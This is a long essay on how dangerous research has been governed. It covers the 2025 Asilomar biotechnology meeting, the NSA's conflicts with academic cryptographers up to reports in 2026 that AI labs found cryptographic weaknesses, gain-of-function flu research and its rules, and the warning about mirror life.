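In 2017, AI researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre to draw up a set of principles, which gained some prestige from the location. Biologists returned in February 2025 for a meeting named "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Its lead organiser, the historian Luis Campos, told the audience that people remember the 1975 conference as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist attempt to escape regulation (Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

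The organisers had taken the criticism of the guest list seriously. About 300 people came from 25 countries, including China, which had sent nobody in 1975. They included social scientists, artists, members of Indigenous groups and about 60 younger researchers. They discussed biological weapons, AI in biology, synthetic cells, mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), the release of engineered organisms, and the public's role in all these areas.

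With so many subjects, nobody expected a single agreed statement, so participants drafted documents they called "entreaties" and published any that at least 10% of them endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes some of the 27 that qualified. One condemns biological weapons, and another proposes graded access to the data behind AI models for biology, patterned on the old containment levels.

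Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) finds the 2025 entreaty weaker than the 1975 promise it commemorated. In 1975 the scientists promised to restrain themselves, and NIH could turn that promise into rules. An entreaty asks someone else to act, so it gives a regulator no commitment to ratify. The contrast is fair, but the 1975 promise would have had much less effect without a funder ready to adopt it the next day.

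Outside critics thought the meeting was still too closed. In a joint statement, 49 organisations and 41 individuals rejected it as a "closed-door event of screened participants", and GMWatch reported that several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied and failed to get in. At least one critic did attend: Kosmehl (2025), who works for the campaign group Save Our Seeds, went on a grant and published a critical account. Shortly before the meeting, Hurlbut (2025) had raised a more fundamental objection in *Taking responsibility*, arguing that scientific self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has in the end produced "reactive distrust". The long dispute over genetically modified crops supports his argument, although Cambridge, where citizens examined the research themselves and then accepted it, has since become one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

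Cobb, who took part, noticed that the discussion was narrow despite the broad invitation list. Hardly anyone talked about editing human embryos or about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though the organisers had put the virus work on the programme. Few people criticised the biotechnology industry directly.

The group on AI and biology discussed a recent failure of self-restraint. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of a wide range of organisms, deliberately left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had added the missing data and posted the altered model online for anyone to download.

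## Cryptography and the NSA, from 1975 to 2026

The biologists at Asilomar decided for themselves which experiments to postpone, but in cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to oversee academic research from outside the profession. The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications for the US government, and in the 1970s its officials feared that published research would teach other governments to protect their messages. They could hardly prove the danger without revealing whose messages they were reading, and many academics suspected that the agency simply wanted everyone else to have weak codes.

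### Public keys, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which was impractical for strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way around this, and the next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised the system known as RSA. In public-key encryption each person has two keys, one to publish and one to keep secret. A toy version of RSA starts by multiplying two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. The public key is 33 and the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 7. To send the message 4, a stranger works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner works out 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Anyone who can split 33 back into its primes can find the private key, but when the number is hundreds of digits long, finding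 its primes is far harder than multiplying them.

James Ellis, at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, had shown in 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks worked out what was essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a version of Diffie and Hellman's method soon afterwards. GCHQ made little use of the work and kept it secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Conditions for secrecy were nearly ideal, since everyone who knew about the work held a security clearance, but outsiders still caught up with Cocks in four years.

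### The letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, which was about to hold a conference on information theory. American export law treated cryptographic equipment and technical data about it as munitions. Meyer warned that researchers who published or presented such data to foreigners might need a government licence. He wrote as a private member, but reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA.

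Because of the letter, the MIT group sought legal advice before mailing copies of their paper, which they had offered to readers of *Scientific American* and thousands had requested. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university could defend him more easily than his students, so he presented their papers for them at the conference that October. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had sent the letter on his own initiative. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas.

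By then the NSA had tried another law, the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government forbid patent applicants to discuss their inventions. Violators face up to two years in prison. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. Carl Nicolai and three other inventors in Seattle received one for a cheap voice scrambler. Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government withdrew Davida's order within about two months. Nicolai's group, which had no university to support it, remained under its order until October.

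### Inman's argument

Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become the NSA's director the same month Meyer sent his letter, decided that the agency had to explain itself. In a speech in January 1979, he argued that unrestrained public discussion of cryptography could seriously damage the government's ability to read foreign messages and protect its own. He wanted controls on a small core of sensitive work, in effect a narrower version of Restricted Data, and suggested that Congress might have to provide them.

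Inman's argument was not unreasonable. A government that learns its cipher is weak will change it, and the country that was reading its messages may never regain access. But outsiders had to trust the agency that wanted the controls to tell them how large this loss would be. They could also object that Inman had not adequately addressed the harm to banks and ordinary people, who would need good encryption as they began to use computers. The NSA had no duty to most of them.

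At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought together mathematicians, computer scientists and administrators to look for a compromise. The group included Hellman and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 it proposed that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. If the agency objected and the author disagreed, a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director, would give its opinion, but the author could still publish.

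Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that review would discourage research the country needed to protect its computers, and that the NSA could do its job the old-fashioned way, by staying ahead of others.

The proposal resembled the physicists' arrangement of 1940, but conditions were much less favorable. Breit was a fellow physicist who wrote to journal editors as France was falling. In 1981 there was no war, the request went to individual authors, and the reviewers worked for an agency with its own interest in the result. Some researchers submitted papers, and the NSA asked for few changes. Most did not take part, and the field soon had its own association and annual conferences.

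The NSA also lacked the power over funding that had made biologists comply. In the mid-1970s one of its officials told the National Science Foundation that only the NSA could legally pay for cryptographic research, but the foundation's lawyers found no such law. In 1980 Adleman learned that the NSA wanted to pay for part of a project he had submitted to the foundation. He refused, fearing the conditions that might come with the money, and the foundation eventually paid.

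In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a meeting of scientists that voluntary review might extend to other fields, including lasers and crop forecasts. He warned that they might face harsher laws if they refused. Neither the wider review nor the harsher laws came about.

Two later cases show how little control the government had. In January 1987 it imposed a secrecy order on an invention by Shamir and two colleagues, all Israelis working in Israel, who had already lectured on it abroad. Officials withdrew the order within days. In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but a reviewer passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

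### The cipher the NSA improved and weakened

The NSA was well ahead of the academics on at least one important subject. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted a design, and the NSA helped evaluate it. The bureau published the proposal in March 1975 and adopted it the next year as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which banks came to rely on.

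Critics suspected that the NSA might have hidden a weakness in the cipher's tables of numbers, which it had influenced and whose design nobody would explain. They also thought the key was too short. A DES key has 56 bits (ones and zeros), so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. An intelligence agency could afford such a machine, though a criminal could not.

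The suspicion about the tables turned out to be wrong. In 1990 Shamir and another Israeli cryptographer, Eli Biham, published a powerful general method for attacking ciphers of this type and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known about the method in 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. IBM had kept quiet at the NSA's request, because explaining the tables would have revealed the method.

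The critics were right that the key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) was too short. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys. The NSA also tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so a 48-bit key would have made DES 256 times easier to break than the 56-bit key did. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

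The NSA had therefore protected DES users from nearly everyone except organisations as rich as itself. Keeping the method secret gave the agency an advantage for about sixteen years, much longer than GCHQ's four, but it also left other designers unable to defend their ciphers against the method. FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, proved badly vulnerable to it, which may have suited a code-breaking agency but not the cipher's users.

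### Clipper and the export rules

By the early 1990s the government could no longer hope to keep strong encryption from the public, so it tried to make sure it could still decrypt the public's communications. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that manufacturers put a chip called Clipper in telephones. The chip would encrypt calls with a secret NSA-designed cipher that was considerably stronger than DES. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, which would give their halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap.

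Each scrambled call would carry a block of data identifying the key investigators needed, and the receiving chip was supposed to reject any call whose block was not genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, discovered that a user could substitute a fake block that the other chip would accept. A criminal could then use the NSA's encryption without the police being able to decrypt the calls. The agency replied that the trick took too long to be practical on a telephone call, which may have been true. The government had already allowed a few outside experts to inspect the secret cipher, and they had found nothing seriously wrong with it, but the flaw was in another part of the system.

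Clipper would probably have failed anyway. In an early 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone to which the US government held the keys, and criminals could buy a different one. Few people bought the phones, and the administration soon dropped the plan.

Under US export controls, American companies could generally sell only weak encryption abroad, so many sold the same weak product at home. The government spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program, PGP, had spread overseas through the internet, and closed the case in 1996 without charges. The rules had become hard to defend because an American could export a printed book of encryption code but needed a licence to export the same code on a disk.

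In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, set up at Congress's request, examined the NSA's claim that outsiders would support the controls if they knew what officials knew. The test was about as fair as possible, because thirteen of the committee's sixteen members received security clearances and secret briefings. Those thirteen concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without classified information, and the full committee judged that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

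In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that controls on publishing encryption code violated freedom of speech, although it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export most consumer encryption after a technical review. The old rules were still causing harm in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak encryption that software makers had included for export in the 1990s.

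### What the 2013 disclosures did to trust

Many cryptographers thought they had won the argument over encryption in 2000. In September 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which showed that the agency was still trying to weaken encryption. It was spending about $250 million a year on a project that included secretly influencing the design of commercial products to make them easier to break. The documents also described efforts to influence encryption standards.

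The NSA came under suspicion of building a back door into a random-number generator that NIST had standardised in 2006. Encryption needs unpredictable numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can recover the keys. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers had pointed out that whoever chose the generator's constants, which the NSA had supplied, could have kept a hidden way to predict its output. NIST told people to stop using the generator in September 2013 and later withdrew it. In 2015 the NSA's former research director wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator once researchers raised the problem. He called the failure to do so regrettable but did not admit to a back door.

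A backdoor is also dangerous because its builder may lose control of it. In December 2015 the network company Juniper announced that intruders had altered the code in its firewalls. Outside researchers found that the intruders had changed a constant in Juniper's version of the Dual EC random number generator, which would have let them read encrypted traffic.

DES had given people some reason to think the NSA's unexplained advice might help them, but after 2013 they had strong reason to assume it would harm them, even when it was sound. In 2018 an international standards body declined to adopt two ciphers designed by the NSA. Delegates from several countries, including American allies, did not trust the designers, although nobody had found a serious weakness in either cipher.

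### What openness gained and cost

Cryptographers working in public have produced most of the encryption that people now use. When DES needed replacing, NIST held a public competition in which cryptographers attacked one another's designs. Two Belgians won it in 2000, and the NSA later approved their cipher for top-secret American documents. A 2018 study for NIST estimated the cipher's economic benefit at $250 billion over twenty years, although NIST had an interest in a large figure. Public testing also caught bad designs early. In 2022, academics used ordinary computers to break two candidates for a later set of standards before anyone depended on either.

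The losses are harder to measure because the agencies keep them secret. In 2016 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said that Snowden's disclosures had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years, and that this had made it harder to collect intelligence on terrorists. He was probably right that some sources disappeared. Outsiders cannot check how much that mattered, and one related official figure was wrong. For months the FBI said that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 phones in one year. In 2018 it admitted a counting error, and *The Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

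Inman later changed his mind. He told *Stanford Magazine* in 2014 that, with hindsight, he would have been more interested in how quickly the academics could make encryption available to protect American secrets, and he mentioned the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter. His 1979 warning was partly right, since encryption did make the NSA's work harder, but he had underestimated how much the United States would need it.

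### What the AI companies found

By late November 2026, AI models were proving so many mathematical results that people wondered what the models had found in cryptography. The consultant Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, noted that the subject was "conspicuously missing" from the fields in which companies had recently published AI-assisted proofs. During the Second World War, Georgy Flerov had inferred secret research from a similar gap in American physics journals. Cook was more cautious, because breaking a cipher takes a new idea, whereas many of the famous proofs confirmed what mathematicians already believed.

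The suspicion was at least partly correct. On 2 December the NSA and two other government offices confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Officials said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Eight companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, supported the call (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

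On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that they would move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

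Anthropic had published a different result on 30 November, about the mathematics behind some of the new standards, and many people confused the two. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) explained that the published attack would require a quantum computer vastly more powerful than any that exists. He runs a company that uses a rival kind of cryptography, but other experts also saw no practical threat.

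Officials had tried to warn people without helping attackers, which led to a week of confusion. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, quoted an unnamed official as saying that "people don't need to hoard food".

### The reported pause

The evidence for a government-requested pause in research is weaker, because it comes mostly from unnamed sources. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the story emerged. The Information reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from the mathematics of breaking encryption, and *The New York Times* then reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused this work at the NSA's request. On 6 December two sources told Reuters that Google had paused too. One of them said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October (*US NSA weighing restrictions on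 AI-powered cryptography work*, Reuters via Geo News, 2026).

The same sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, a "first look" by the agency at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users could do. Reuters could not establish whether these measures would be binding or who would enforce them.

In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the government had asked for a pause after the companies said they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. He was unsure whether all of them had complied. He also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. "In some ways, it's like a secret regulatory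 regime," he wrote, and he approved of it. He named no models or sources for this.

On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true of AI in general even if the agency had asked for a halt to one kind of research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming some arrangement when he said on a podcast that who sees such work, and when, was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". But in their joint statement the companies announced no pause and defended testing models for cryptographic ability as good practice.

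### Disclosure and discovery

The companies' statement cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Goldwasser argued that being cautious about disclosing a discovery is different from slowing discovery itself. She welcomed closer coordination between the companies, the agencies and academics, and agreed that defenders may need time before a dangerous result becomes public. But she did not think anyone could confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for her work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

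The historical record mostly supports her. Outsiders working without AI took four years to discover GCHQ's secret, and in 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within months. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a Chinese laboratory could have equally capable models before most of the internet has changed its encryption.

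The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and a pause would leave fewer results to steal. Once researchers know that a system is weak, they can tell people to replace it. A better attack adds little to that warning but would be valuable to a thief, so a short halt to work on attacks against the old systems may be sensible. The case for pausing research on the new standards is much weaker, because they need as much testing as possible before everyone depends on them. The reports do not make clear whether the pause distinguishes between the two kinds of research.

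Clearances would bring back an old problem for the many foreign experts at AI companies. One of the Reuters sources said that some could have their own work classified and lose access to it, much as Shamir's group nearly did in 1987. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that large companies and independent experts thought such controls would harm national security.

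The NSA also has to ask people who remember 2013 to trust it. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. There is no public evidence that it did, and only people with access to its secrets could say. His claim that the NSA has shut down the companies' research goes further than what Reuters reported. But he also finds that the agency, which many cryptographers regard as hostile, has given the public more useful technical information than anyone else. NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, issued one short statement on 3 December that named no affected algorithms. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, and outside cryptographers to receive briefings they are free to discuss.

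## Dangerous virus research and mirror life

The mathematicians who resisted the NSA were arguing with an agency outside their profession. But when two virologists tried to publish papers on bird flu in 2011, a government advisory board made up largely of fellow scientists objected. Within months, the board had split.

The papers concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. They had probably caught it from birds, since the virus did not spread between people. Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had each created a form that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use in place of people. Such work became known as gain-of-function research, a loose term for giving an organism new properties. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most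 dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

NIH had paid for both studies. Kawaoka had submitted his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier his to *Science*, and the editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for its opinion. The government had set up this board to advise on dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm.

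In December 2011 the board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals publish the papers only without the details needed to repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it worried most about a deliberate attack, and then about accidents by people copying the experiments. The board could only advise, but both journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

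### Twelve votes to six

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. By then the authors had revised their papers and presented unpublished data to a World Health Organization panel, which favoured full publication. The board heard from the authors and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

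The majority thought neither paper would help anyone do harm soon, because neither seemed to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and they feared that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States appeared to be hiding some. The six dissenters thought the virus in Fouchier's manuscript did spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the natural one. They also doubted that existing surveillance could spot such a strain before it had spread.

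The board members disagreed partly about values and partly about what a paper in front of them showed. An official who wanted to defer to the experts would have had to choose between two groups. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained in a letter, which soon leaked, that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result it did. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* gives Kawaoka's explanation that the board had come to understand the work's importance for public health.

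The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised paper to an American journal. He objected, applied anyway and received one. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had announced a 60-day moratorium on research that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They extended it and ended it after a year. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes how three leading flu researchers called for work to resume because the conditions for it "have been met in some countries" and were close to being met in others. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who had named a meeting to review their pause, the flu researchers decided for themselves when to end theirs. NIH issued its rules for funding H5N1 work a month after the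 moratorium ended.

### Once in 5,000 years, or once in 33 billion

Fouchier and Kawaoka argued, reasonably, that nature might produce a similar virus at any time and that health officials needed to know which changes to look for. American health officials did draw up a list of genetic changes to watch for in H5N1. But the argument had no bearing on the risk that the laboratory virus would escape. Removing details from a paper would not reduce that risk either, and as critics focused more on accidents, they began asking whether anyone should do the experiments at all.

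The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, became the best known of these critics. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the research ethics principles written after the trials of Nazi doctors. The code requires an experiment that risks human life to offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method could provide. They thought these experiments met neither requirement, since researchers could learn much of what they needed without creating a new virus capable of causing a pandemic.

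They also estimated the risk. American high-containment laboratories had reported about one accidental infection for every 500 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the chance of at least one infection would be 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. If an infected researcher had a 10% chance of starting a wide outbreak, the low end of an earlier estimate for flu, the whole programme would have nearly a 2% chance of causing one. For a single laboratory, this is about one outbreak every 5,000 years.

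Fouchier replied in the journal *mBio* in 2015 that average figures did not apply to his laboratory, which had extra equipment, vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone exposed. After allowing for each precaution, he concluded that an infection should spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than six million. Fouchier was surely right that his laboratory was safer than average, but his figure is hard to believe. Multiplying several small probabilities gives a reliable answer only if the precautions fail independently, and a careless worker or a mislabelled tube can defeat several of them at once. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovered that its staff had shipped live anthrax in place of dead samples and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. The same year, NIH found forgotten vials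 of smallpox. None of these incidents involved an enhanced virus, but they happened at institutions that should have been among the most careful in the country.

After the incidents, Lipsitch and others formed the Cambridge Working Group, which wanted scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until the risks had been objectively assessed. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, maintained that such research was safe and essential, and that its risks and benefits were "difficult to assess accurately". If that was true, the virologists could not show outsiders that the research was safe.

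### Three projects in five years

In October 2014 the government responded to the accidents by pausing funding for work that might make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous to mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, though NIH soon let ten continue. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework requiring a departmental panel to review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms control group, thought the principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

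By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. The framework covered only viruses likely to be both highly transmissible and highly lethal, and NIH, which wanted to fund the research, decided which proposals to send to the panel. The department kept the reviewers' names secret. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, complained in *The Washington Post* in 2019 that the government had approved new flu experiments without explaining why to the public.

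Outsiders could not tell whether the small number of reviews meant that few scientists had proposed dangerous work or that the system had overlooked it. In 2020, the difference suddenly mattered to many people.

### What COVID-19 did to trust

COVID-19 was first identified in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses. NIH had helped fund some of that laboratory's work through EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, and had decided the work did not need the panel's review.

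Nobody has settled where the Covid-19 virus came from. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group found that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had withheld information. Among American intelligence agencies, the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin by early 2025, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council had favoured a natural one, nearly all of them with low confidence. A Republican-led committee of the House of Representatives concluded in December 2024 that a laboratory accident was the likely cause. In a survey published that year by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 experts gave, on average, a 77% chance of a natural origin and a 21% chance of a research accident.

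If the virus escaped from a laboratory, scientists' oversight of their own work failed, and millions of people died as a result. But several things damaged trust whether the virus came from a laboratory or an animal market. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin. Peter Daszak, the president of EcoHealth Alliance, had organised the letter, which did not mention his organisation's work with the Wuhan laboratory. The journal published a fuller statement of his interests sixteen months later.

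In March 2020 five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible for the origin of the virus that causes Covid-19. Messages released by Congress in 2023 showed that some of them had privately taken the possibility much more seriously a few weeks earlier. They replied that they had changed their minds as evidence came in, as scientists should, but readers of the paper saw only the confident conclusion.

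The department's inspector general reported in January 2023 that NIH had not monitored EcoHealth's grants effectively. EcoHealth had submitted one progress report nearly two years late. This finding, too, does not depend on where the virus came from.

Public opinion shifted considerably towards a laboratory origin. In a Pew survey in March 2020, 29% of Americans thought the virus had been made in a laboratory, and 43% thought it had come about naturally. In a Quinnipiac poll three years later, 64% believed it had leaked from a laboratory and 22% favoured natural transmission. The questions differed, so the polls give only a rough measure of the change. Pew also found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023, then recovered slightly to 76% in 2024, when it was 88% among Democrats but only 66% among Republicans.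 These figures cover all scientists, and arguments about masks, school closures and vaccines must account for some of the fall.

In January 2023, 156 virologists published a reply, *Virology under the Microscope*, in the journals of the American Society for Microbiology. They argued that the evidence favoured an animal origin for SARS-CoV-2, that American laboratories already worked under several layers of regulation, and that research on dangerous viruses had made vaccines and treatments possible. They feared that vague new rules would leave the country less able to respond to the next outbreak. Most experts agree with them about the origin. Their account of the regulations is less reassuring, because one of the layers was a committee that had reviewed only three projects.

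### From review to prohibition

The NSABB began reconsidering the rules in January 2020 but paused the work so that its members could deal with the pandemic. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that COVID-19 had strengthened the critics' case for covering more viruses, because it caused a disaster despite killing only a tiny fraction of the people infected.

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy, to take effect a year later. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted that the public would still not learn much about the risky projects. Epstein criticized the policy for dropping what he called the "No Blue Sky" principle. Under that principle, which was part of the 2013 rules, NIH could fund work on an enhanced H5N1 virus only if the virus could also have arisen naturally. The aim was to stop scientists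 from creating a disease that would otherwise never have threatened anyone.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the new rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace them within 120 days and suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts worried about its vague wording. The White House missed the deadline, Reason (2025) reported, and finished the replacement more than ten months late.

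That replacement, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), bans federal funding for research that has a "substantial risk" of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a disease easier to spread, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that "could potentially" produce one of them needs approval from a single new review body, whose members must include experts in security and ethics as well as biology. Funding agencies therefore no longer decide alone which of their projects are too dangerous.

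Scientists still make the initial judgment about which category their work belongs to, and they must certify it in writing before they apply. Anyone who fails to recognise and report banned research can lose federal funding for up to five years. The American Society for Microbiology called the difference between the two categories ambiguous. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, but he thought the possible ways of applying the new rules "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

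The suspensions of 2025 give some support to the worry about vagueness. A Chinese translation of a *Science* report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), says 40 projects were stopped. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied only the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that researchers often do an experiment because they cannot predict what it will produce.

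Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to explain how they would apply the policy, although another passage in the same document gives them until January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the NIH guidance as forthcoming, and the suspended projects had not resumed.

Virologists have largely lost control of these decisions. Many think the new rules are badly designed, and they may be right, but their profession had more than ten years to agree on better ones. It failed to, partly because the people who knew most about the viruses would have had to stop their own work.

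### The warning about mirror life

Researchers who hoped to build mirror life had the same conflict of interest, but several decided that nobody should build it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth mostly uses only one of each. Its proteins are made of "left-handed" building blocks, and its DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Chemists already make some mirror-image molecules, which can be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has come close to making a living mirror cell.

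In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering their usual defences. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and acknowledged much uncertainty, but they concluded that nobody should create them unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe. They asked funders not to support that goal, but did not object to mirror-image drugs.

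The signatories included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, the geneticists George Church and Craig Venter, and specialists in immunology, ecology and plant disease. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had particular authority because she had given up her own work towards a mirror cell, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka's critics had mostly wanted to stop other people's experiments.

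The idea gained support quickly. Scientists, ethicists and officials met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and again in Manchester that September. They broadly agreed that nobody should make a mirror organism, but they did not agree on which earlier steps should also be off limits. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In July 2026, little more than nineteen months after the warning, the American government included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding. It had taken nearly six years to get from the moratorium on bird flu research to a permanent review system that also covered other viruses.

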